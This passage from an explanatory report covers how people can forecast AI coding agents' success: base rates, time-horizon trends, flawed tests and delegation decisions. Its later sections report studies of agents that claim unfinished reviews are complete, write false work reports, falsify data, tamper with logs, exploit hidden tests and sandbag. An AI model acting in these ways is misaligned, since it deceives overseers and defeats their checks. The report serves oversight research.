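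The forecasts were much weaker when the whole benchmark was new. With task features from the other three benchmarks, the best AUROC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO. Ge and colleagues call difficulties predicted this way a coarse first estimate, to be refined as results come in.

### Why these figures look better than self-reports

Comparing these numbers with the AUROC of 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for agents' own estimates would be unfair to the agents' estimates, because Ge and colleagues pool the results of many agents. When their AUROC compares a success with a failure, the two attempts may come from different agents. A predictor can then rank the attempts correctly based only on which agent is stronger.

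The table's first row shows the size of this effect. An agent's average success rate gives the same forecast for every task, so its AUROC for any single agent is exactly 0.5. The pooled figure of 0.66 to 0.73 comes entirely from differences between agents. The third row is unaffected, because other agents' success rate on a task gives the same forecast whichever new agent attempts it.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, criticise the measure for this reason. For two attempts, one a success by agent a on task t and the other a failure by agent a′ on task t′, the pooled AUROC is

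P(θₐ − θₐ′ > d̂ₜ − d̂ₜ′)

where d̂ is the predicted difficulty. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the right side is zero, and the AUROC is simply the chance that the successful attempt came from the stronger agent. On their data, from 497 agents and 17 benchmarks, this empty predictor had an AUROC of 0.715. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the figure to 0.806, although such a predictor cannot put any two tasks from the same benchmark in order.

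They therefore measured how well predicted difficulties matched the true order of tasks within each benchmark, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Their best predictor reached 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unfamiliar ones. If difficulties follow bell curves, it would correctly pick the harder of two tasks about 64% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 58% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor is informative, but much less so than an AUROC of 0.8 suggests.

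Some of Ge and colleagues' features also come from material an overseer wouldn't have, including the reference solution and the tests that decide whether an attempt passes. When the language model rated only the problem statement, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for the full set of features. Leaving out just the solution made little difference on three of the benchmarks but lowered the AUROC on GSO from 0.77 to 0.73, perhaps because an expert's optimised code shows how much work the speed-up took.

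A fair comparison would use one agent at a time and only information available before the work starts. An overseer could use her own log to compare the difficulty formula's predictions with the agent's estimates. She can also examine tasks that turn out much harder than the formula predicted. Krsteski and Meyer found that such gaps can point to tasks that were impossible as set or to faults in the checks that graded them. If a log contained many of these tasks, a capable agent's base rate would look too low.

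## Whether past success rates carry over to new models and new work

A base rate from past attempts predicts the next one well only if the agent, the work and the way of judging success have stayed the same, and with AI agents all three keep changing. The old rate is too low for a better agent, and too high if the new work is harder or some of the recorded successes weren't real.

### How quickly a record goes out of date

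METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how fast agents improve. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, the leading models' 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

On METR's logistic curve, each doubling of the horizon multiplies an agent's odds of success on a given task by 2^b, where b is the slope. After k doublings, a task that once had an even chance of success has a chance of

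P = 2^(kb) / (1 + 2^(kb))

An overseer who still forecasts 50% adds (P − 0.5)² to her expected Brier score. With Claude Opus 4.6's slope of 0.56, the results are:

| Doublings since the record | Chance of success now | Added Brier score | Time, at 131 days each | Time, at 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.01 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 68% | 0.03 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 76% | 0.07 | 13 months | 9 months |

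GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence about its finished patches added about 0.14. A record three doublings old would add about half as much, but this depends on the slope. If METR counts every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's slope rises to about 0.92, and the old record would also add 0.14.

The calculation also assumes that tasks get harder for agents at a steady rate as they take people longer. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily at other lengths. The calculation should therefore work better for current agents, whose horizons are hours long, than it would have for models from 2024.

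An overseer needs only the ratio between two horizons for this calculation, and the ratio is more reliable than either horizon alone. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Such an error cancels out of the ratio if it affects all models equally.

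An overseer sees success rates jump when she switches models. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about 5. Her record of Opus 4.5's success rate on 5-hour tasks would have been sound until she switched to Opus 4.6, when it would have become about 12 percentage points too low. Changing the software around a model can also change its success rate. When METR moved its tests to a new framework, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks.

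Progress may also have sped up. METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

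### Passing a test and doing the job

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. In its original horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR reported that agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

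*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, suggests how large that drop can be. It reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor quality or broken conventions. If that proportion held for an overseer's project, an agent with a 60% pass rate would produce acceptable code 30% of the time. Forecasting 60% would then add 0.09 to her Brier score, more than three doublings of drift add in the table.

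OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for work completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Cost of using March's rate in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.05 |

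The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. METR's trend of one doubling every 89 days, with a slope of 0.56, would have raised them by a factor of 2.5 over those seven months. Success in real work therefore improved at least as fast as the trend implies, though some of the improvement could come from researchers learning what to delegate and how to explain it.

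Success levels on benchmarks may not carry over to companies' internal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He calculated that the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted.

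A 33-fold difference in task length corresponds to a more modest difference in success rate, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.56, a task with an 80% chance of success on the benchmarks would have a 36% chance in OpenAI's work, which is still a gap of 44 points. Naam inferred his benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, and some of the researchers' tasks may have been impossible, an objection he discusses. The two sources may also measure human time differently, since METR times people who are new to a project. Even if the true gap were half as large, an overseer would predict more accurately from a months-old record of her own work than from a new benchmark.

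Her own record has to be specific to the kind of task, though. In the same OpenAI data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Harder tasks for better agents

People give better agents harder work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. An overseer who gives an improved agent harder tasks also changes its base rate of success, sometimes enough to hide the improvement.

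In this made-up example, she delegates 100 tasks to an old agent and 100 to a new one:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 56 of 80 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 62% |
| New agent | 32 of 40 (80%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | 59% |

The new agent is better at both kinds of task, yet the overall success rate she sees has fallen. If she forecasts 59% for every task, she will be 14 points too high on long tasks and 21 points too low on short ones. In the extreme case, an overseer who always delegates tasks exactly as long as the agent's 50% horizon will see a 50% success rate every year, however much the agents improve.

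Keeping separate records for short and long tasks solves this problem, but work can also get harder without taking longer. Once an agent handles routine bugs well, an engineer may start giving it bugs she doesn't understand. These bugs could take her no longer to fix on average but be much harder for the agent.

### Successes that weren't real

A past success rate can also be inaccurate because the tasks used to measure it were flawed. When METR revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 of the original 170 and redefined another 40, about a third in total, even though a specialist organisation had already checked them. It usually did so because the description was confusing, the scoring program had errors, or agents could pass the task without doing the work.

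To see what such faults do to a base rate, let p be the true success rate, α the share of failures that the test passes, and β the share of successes that it fails. The measured rate is then

q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

Suppose a test wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would have a measured rate of 35.5%, and one with a true rate of 95% would have a measured rate of 90.75%. False passes matter most when an agent usually fails. As the agent improves, false failures become the larger source of error, and an apparent limit on its ability may only reflect errors in the tests.

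Agents can produce more false passes by exploiting the scoring. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

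METR normally counts cheating runs as failures. It also tried the two alternatives, and the horizon changed greatly. The last column shows the forecast for an 8-hour task based on each horizon, assuming a slope of 0.56.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Forecast for an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 55% |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 77% |
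| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | at least 88% |

METR considers none of these horizons a robust measurement. An overseer who wants correct work would naturally count runs with cheating as failures, since an agent that cheats has not done what she asked. But this may understate what the agent could do if it had no way to cheat. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

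Human help can also inflate an agent's success rate. OpenAI found that over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An engineer who logs these as unassisted successes is measuring how often she and the agent succeed together, which is the wrong base rate for a task the agent will do unattended overnight.

She can estimate how far off her log is by checking a sample by hand. If g is the share of recorded successes that hold up and w is the share of recorded failures that were actually fine, then

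true rate = q · g + (1 − q) · w

Suppose an agent's log shows a 60% success rate, and a checked sample of runs suggests that 84% of the logged successes and 4% of the logged failures were good work. The true success rate would then be about 52%. A reviewer who can check only a few runs should mostly check logged successes, since she would otherwise accept those.

### When agents outgrow the tasks

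METR doubts its measurements above 16 hours because it has few long tasks. It increased the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people completing only five of those and estimated the length of the rest. According to *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the expanded set "now nearly saturated".

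In METR's newest assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Saturation is a smaller problem for an overseer than for METR. If an agent completes 97% of her routine bug fixes, that rate is an excellent forecast for the next one, with a very low Brier score. The record is inadequate only for predicting success on much longer tasks, because many different curves fit the results on easy tasks. METR had this problem with Sol, so it used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

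### Forecasts of AI progress

If agents improve steadily, an overseer could extrapolate the trend and adjust her base rate in advance. Forecasters who have tried this with AI capabilities have sometimes overestimated progress and sometimes underestimated it.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

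Her difficulty was partly in choosing a reference class, because extrapolating a trend also requires choosing which period to fit. A five-hour horizon grows to about 17 hours by the end of the year if it doubles every 196 days, 32 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 77 hours if it doubles every 89 days. METR published the two faster rates two weeks after she made her forecast, although its earlier data had already shown some signs of a similar acceleration. The choice of period alone changes the projection by a factor of 4.5, while her 20th and 80th percentiles differed by a factor of 2.7.

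The forecast is also hard to score because Sol's result depends on how METR counts the cheating runs. That choice alone determines whether the result is 11.3 hours, which would fall below her range, or 71 hours, which would fall above it.

Ryan Greenblatt described an error in the other direction. Before 2025, he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by that August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he reported that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, perhaps 50% faster than the historical pace but without any very large jumps. The simple trend would have served him better than the detailed arguments, whereas Cotra stayed close to a trend that was out of date.

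### Are old reference classes obsolete?

Some writers on AI go further and argue that records of how long projects take, or how often new companies succeed, no longer apply, because most of them come from a time when nobody had AI to help. They think anyone who relies on these records will be far too cautious. In their view, AI has made the best outcome of an ambitious project much better without making the worst outcome any worse.

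That is a good argument against using a 2020 record unchanged, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be. The developers in METR's 2025 trial also believed that AI had changed what they could do, and they were wrong about whether it made them faster or slower. An overseer of agents is in a better position than an entrepreneur because she gets new evidence every day. She can't keep the same uplifts for years, as railway planners could because overruns hardly changed, but she can give recent results more weight.

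A simple method halves a result's weight each time a fixed period, the half-life, passes. With a short half-life, the success rate reflects recent changes in the agent but averages few results, so it varies more by chance. The table shows this trade-off for an overseer who logs one task a day. It assumes that the agent's current chance of success is 50%, its horizon doubles steadily every 89 days, and the slope is 0.56.

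| Weighting of past results | How far the rate lags behind | Standard error | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 10 days | 2 points | 9 points | 0.009 |
| Half-life of 30 days | 5 points | 5 points | 0.005 |
| Half-life of 90 days | 13 points | 3 points | 0.017 |
| Last 365 days, equal weights | 18 points | 3 points | 0.033 |

A half-life of about a month works best here. She could use a shorter one if she had ten tasks a day, and would need a longer one if she had one task a week.

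When a new model arrives, she can do better than wait for the old results to fade. If an outside evaluator has measured both models' horizons, she can shift her old rate:

logit(new rate) = logit(old rate) + b · ln(new horizon / old horizon)

With a slope of 0.56, a 30% success rate becomes 39% for a model with twice the horizon. A forecaster can then treat 39% as the success rate in a small number of imaginary cases and add the real results, as she would when pooling a narrow class with a broad one. If she gives the 39% the weight of 10 cases and the new model completes 11 of its first 20 tasks, the pooled rate is 50%.

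A new model can also estimate its own chance of success before it has a track record. But the overseer will not yet know how inflated that estimate is, and a correction fitted to an older model may adjust it in the wrong direction, as it would have for Claude Opus 5.

### Finding drift in a log

The overseer can test whether her forecasts still hold if she writes each one down before the task starts. The log should also record the date, the model and its tools, the type and expected length of the task, any human help, and how she judged the result. For a batch of tasks with forecasts fᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, she calculates

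D = Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / √(Σᵢ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ))

The numerator is the number of successes minus the number she forecast, and the denominator is the usual size of that difference by chance alone. If the forecasts are right and the tasks are independent, D will lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of batches.

Suppose she forecasts 50% for each of 50 tasks and the agent completes 38. D is 3.7, so the old rate is almost certainly too low. If the agent completes 30, D is 1.4, which could easily be chance. She would need about 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, but only about 26 for a rise to 76%. The smallest drift is the hardest to detect, but it also does the least harm to her forecasts. Missing one doubling worsens her score by only 0.01. She should decide in advance when to run the test, because checking after every task will eventually produce a false alarm.

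A large D doesn't show what has changed. To find out, she can run each new version of the agent on a fixed set of old tasks and carefully check the scoring by hand. If success on the fixed set rises while her daily results stay flat, the new work has probably become harder. If success on the fixed set stays the same but her daily results improve, she may be delegating easier tasks, giving more help or scoring too generously. She will have to replace the fixed set once the agent completes nearly all of it.

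She can use the same log to check whether the agent's own estimates have drifted, by calculating D for the corrected self-reports as well as for the base rate. When the correction fails, she can refit it. If the self-reports stay accurate after a change of model or work that makes the base rate inaccurate, she has a reason to give them more weight at the next change.

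## The cost of wrong forecasts and the incentive to misreport

Some forecasting errors do no harm because the overseer would have made the same decision with an accurate forecast, but others lead her to delegate work she should have kept.

### When to delegate

Suppose a success is worth b to the overseer and a failure costs her c, both compared with not delegating the task. If the chance of success is p, delegating is worth on average

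pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

If τ is this threshold, the average gain from delegating is (b + c)(p − τ). A wrong forecast therefore does harm only when it and the true chance are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the harm grows with the distance between the true chance and the threshold.

With b = c = 1, the threshold is 50%, as in the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered their models. Suppose the overseer has 100 tasks and the agent would complete 30 of them.

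| Decision | Successes | Failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate all 100 tasks | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Delegate none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate 20 tasks picked out by a signal | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Delegate only the tasks the agent would complete | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The base rate is enough to prevent the loss of 40, because 30% is well below the threshold. An overseer who believed self-reports averaging 73%, like those GPT-5.2-Codex gave for its finished patches, would have delegated all 100 tasks. But the base rate gives every task the same forecast, so an overseer who relies on it alone can at best break even. To gain anything, she needs a forecast that separates the tasks the agent is likely to complete from the rest.

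The signal in this example has an AUROC of 0.64, as high as any that Kaddour and colleagues measured, but a signal with that AUROC doesn't always produce a gain. If the agent's estimates for successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, the agent would succeed only 46% of the time on the 20 tasks with the highest estimates, and she would lose about 2. Before relying on a signal, she should check the success rate among the tasks it would lead her to delegate.

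Overseers have different thresholds, which is one reason to judge forecasts by the Brier score. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and b + c is fixed at 1, the average loss from forecasting q when the true chance is p is (q − p)²/2, half the Brier score's penalty for the same error.

The threshold rises with the harm a failure does. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 90%, and delegating the 20 selected tasks would lose the value of 60 successes. If the agent could destroy a customer's only copy of some data, c might be 999 and the threshold 99.9%. To be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is that high, the overseer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Giving the agent a copy of the data to work on would be easier.

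A cheap check has the opposite effect. Suppose the overseer can pay k per task to find every failure before it does harm. Delegating is then worth pb − k, so the threshold falls to k/b. With k = 0.1, she can delegate and check all 100 tasks and gain 20, five times her gain from using the signal. She would delegate whether she forecast a 30% or a 73% chance of success, so the agent's overconfidence doesn't reduce her gain. If the check missed a fifth of the failures, she would still gain 6. A check that finds damage only after it happens doesn't help if the damage can't be undone.

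### Honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation

An estimate can also be wrong because somebody benefits from the error. Flyvbjerg distinguishes two explanations for the misleading forecasts behind many infrastructure projects. One is optimism bias, where planners believe their own figures. The other is strategic misrepresentation, where promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits so that their project is approved over competing ones.

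The experiments on students support honest optimism, because the students had little to gain from misleading anyone. As evidence of strategic misrepresentation, Flyvbjerg points out that cost forecasts err mostly in one direction and did not improve in 70 years, although honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes. The planning researcher Martin Wachs found more direct evidence in interviews with people who had worked on American public transport schemes. Some told him that they had revised their forecasts until the figures satisfied their superiors.

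The statistical argument is weaker than the interviews. Even honest planners may learn slowly, because they wait years to see how a project turned out. Selection can also make errors one-sided. Suppose every railway costs £100 million, and honest planners estimate £80 million half the time and £120 million the other half. If the government builds only the railways with the lower estimate, each will go 25% over budget, although nobody lied and the estimates were right on average.

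Love and his co-authors object that changes in scope can raise costs without any dishonesty. Their objection is fair for a single project. The Edinburgh planners may have cut their allowance for optimism because they believed they had the risks under control, or because a larger budget would have endangered the tram project.

The distinction matters because a strategic forecaster can offset a correction. If a promoter knows that the government will add 40% to every rail estimate, he can submit £71 million instead of £100 million, and the corrected budget will still be about £100 million. Flyvbjerg has therefore argued for changing planners' incentives as well as their methods.

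### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Training could encourage an AI agent to misreport its work, much as career concerns can encourage people to. If the person or model that grades an agent's work sees only its final report, a confident claim of success may earn more reward than an honest account of a partial result. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest this as a possible cause of agents' false reports, though they did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

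To measure how often agents make such claims, Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws. The files for each job were short enough for every model to process all at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

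| Outcome of 100 runs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 39 | 47 | 41 | 18 |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 25 | 13 | 3 | 20 |
| Incomplete, and did not mention it | 0 | 1 | 22 | 54 |
| Incomplete, but claimed a full review | 36 | 39 | 34 | 8 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates are not forecasts for ordinary work.

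False claims are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% had overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each began with a comment. The user found out when the same error came back.

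Two studies of users' problems with agents found that agents sometimes describe their own work inaccurately. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 coding sessions, and about 23% of the problems it identified involved inaccurate self-reporting. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10% of the failures reported by users involved agents misdescribing what they had done. An overseer can't use these percentages as base rates because they are shares of the problems, not of all tasks.

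An agent's admission of failure seems much more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the logs. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. Agents admitted failure or partial completion in 21 other reports, none of which conflicted with the logs. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as 13%. Even so, an overseer has good reason to act on an admission and to check a claim of success.

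AI companies' own tests show large differences in how often models misreport their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test in which a model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of its final messages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

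Anthropic tested its models by asking them to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. But in a study by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. This may be because the coding session's failures were obvious, whereas an agent reviewing files has to notice which ones it never opened. A low rate of false claims on one test therefore does not reliably predict the rate on another kind of work.

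### Error, trained habit and deliberate misreporting

A false report may be a simple error, as when an agent loses track of which files it has opened. It may also be a trained habit, in which the agent claims success at the end, whatever its log contains, because such endings earned reward. Or the agent may recognise that the claim is false and make it anyway to influence the reader. Smyth and colleagues checked only whether a claim contradicted the agent's own record, and avoided judging intent.

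Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This is hard to explain as agents losing track of files, because an agent that had merely lost count should be more likely to overlook one missing file than dozens. The errors in *AgentSWE* are also one-sided, which suggests that they aren't just random mistakes, though the planning fallacy shows that honest errors can be one-sided too.

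In the search-tool test, the fall from 77.8% to 1.6% was probably due more to training than to Astra's greater skill, because saying that a tool is unavailable takes little ability. OpenAI changed both the training data and the way it graded the model's behaviour, but it did not isolate the effect of either change. Earlier, after finding o3's false claims, OpenAI had trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. That correction did not carry over to every kind of task, as the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete file reviews.

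*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that when a file or web page was missing, agents sometimes made up results and presented them confidently, although nobody had told them to lie. This behaviour could be deliberate, but a habit of always producing an answer would look the same.

The best evidence for deliberate misreporting comes from more unusual situations. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, some expected the scoring system to inspect their logs and tried ways to tamper with the logs. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 logs. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave models a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the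 harm inaccurate data would do. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when told to assert something it knows is false.

These cases show that agents can misreport on purpose, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. Reading an agent's reasoning may not settle the question either, because OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information.

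An overseer can correct for a stable habit without knowing its cause, as with a railway uplift. Deliberate misreporting is harder to correct because the agent may change its reports when the overseer changes her rule. These studies also tested claims about finished work, not probabilities stated beforehand, so they don't show whether agents inflate their forecasts to get tasks.

### When a scoring rule rewards honesty

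The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing except the score. She may also care about the decision her forecast leads to. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would benefit from the booking.

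Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and the forecaster believes that it is 30%. Stating 50% would worsen her expected Brier score by (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. If the booking is worth more than that to her, she does better by exaggerating. In general, if the decision she wants is worth v and her true belief p is below the threshold τ, she gains by stating τ whenever

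v > (τ − p)²

If v is 0.04, she will state 50% whenever the true chance of rain is between 30% and 50%. She will still forecast honestly when rain is very unlikely, but her forecasts will be wrong when the mayor is closest to renting the hall.

An agent could face the same incentive if its training rewarded it for completing tasks and it received only tasks to which it gave at least a 50% chance. If each completed task earned a reward of 1, receiving a task would raise the agent's expected reward by its true chance of completing that task. Even with a Brier penalty on every forecast, the agent would gain by stating 50% for any task whose true chance was between about 13% and 50%. Damani and colleagues' training with scoring rules avoided this problem because the model answered every question, however confident it was.

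An overseer who doesn't delegate a task never learns whether the agent would have completed it, whereas the mayor can see whether it rains wherever she holds the ceremony. If the overseer scores only the forecasts for tasks she delegates, an agent trained purely to minimise its penalties could avoid them by always forecasting failure, so that it never receives a task. To prevent this, she could choose some tasks at random, have the agent attempt them whatever it forecasts, and score only those forecasts.

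Boutilier shows that the mayor can restore honesty by compensating the forecaster for the benefit she loses when the ceremony stays in the park. To set the right amount, the mayor has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. A mayor with only a rough idea can't guarantee an honest forecast, but can limit the exaggeration by increasing the penalty for inaccuracy. Making the Brier penalty 100 times larger would shrink the range of beliefs that the forecaster misreports from 20 percentage points to 2.

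Attitudes to risk can also distort a forecast. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a scoring rule that is proper for a forecaster who cares only about the average score may not be proper for one who dislikes risk. With the Brier score, a forecast of 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. A risk-averse forecaster will therefore move her forecasts towards 50%, which understates the difference in difficulty between easy and hard tasks.

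### Records the agent doesn't write

A base rate is harder for an agent to distort than a self-report because it doesn't include the agent's forecast. An agent can raise its self-report by ten points just by stating a different number, but to raise its success rate on 100 checked tasks by the same amount, it has to complete ten more of them or get ten failures marked as successes.

This protection disappears if the overseer fills her log with the agent's own claims. Suppose she had assigned the file reviews in Smyth and colleagues' study and recorded each one as complete unless the agent admitted a gap. Her log would have shown a completion rate of about 87%, although agents opened every file in only 32% of runs. Any correction to the agents' forecasts based on that log would have relied on the agents' false claims.

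Having another model read the report may not be enough, because confident closing language can sway it. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that compares each claim in a report with the agent's log. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points better than the same model did when given a one-line request to find false claims. A checker like this can show that an agent never ran a test, but not that the finished work is good, so the overseer still has to check some results directly.

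Agents can also interfere with a check on results. NIST, the US standards agency, found several cases in agent benchmarks where models exploited the grader or used leaked solutions. The overseer should therefore keep the tests and the log where the agent can't change them. An agent could in principle also lower its base rate by failing on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when researchers told it to.

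The people who keep the record may have their own incentives. A vendor paid for each delegated task has a reason to report a high success rate, much as a railway promoter has a reason to report a low cost. An engineer who wants to hand over a tedious job may be generous when she judges whether the last one succeeded. A colleague with nothing to gain from the next delegation is better placed to check the sample.
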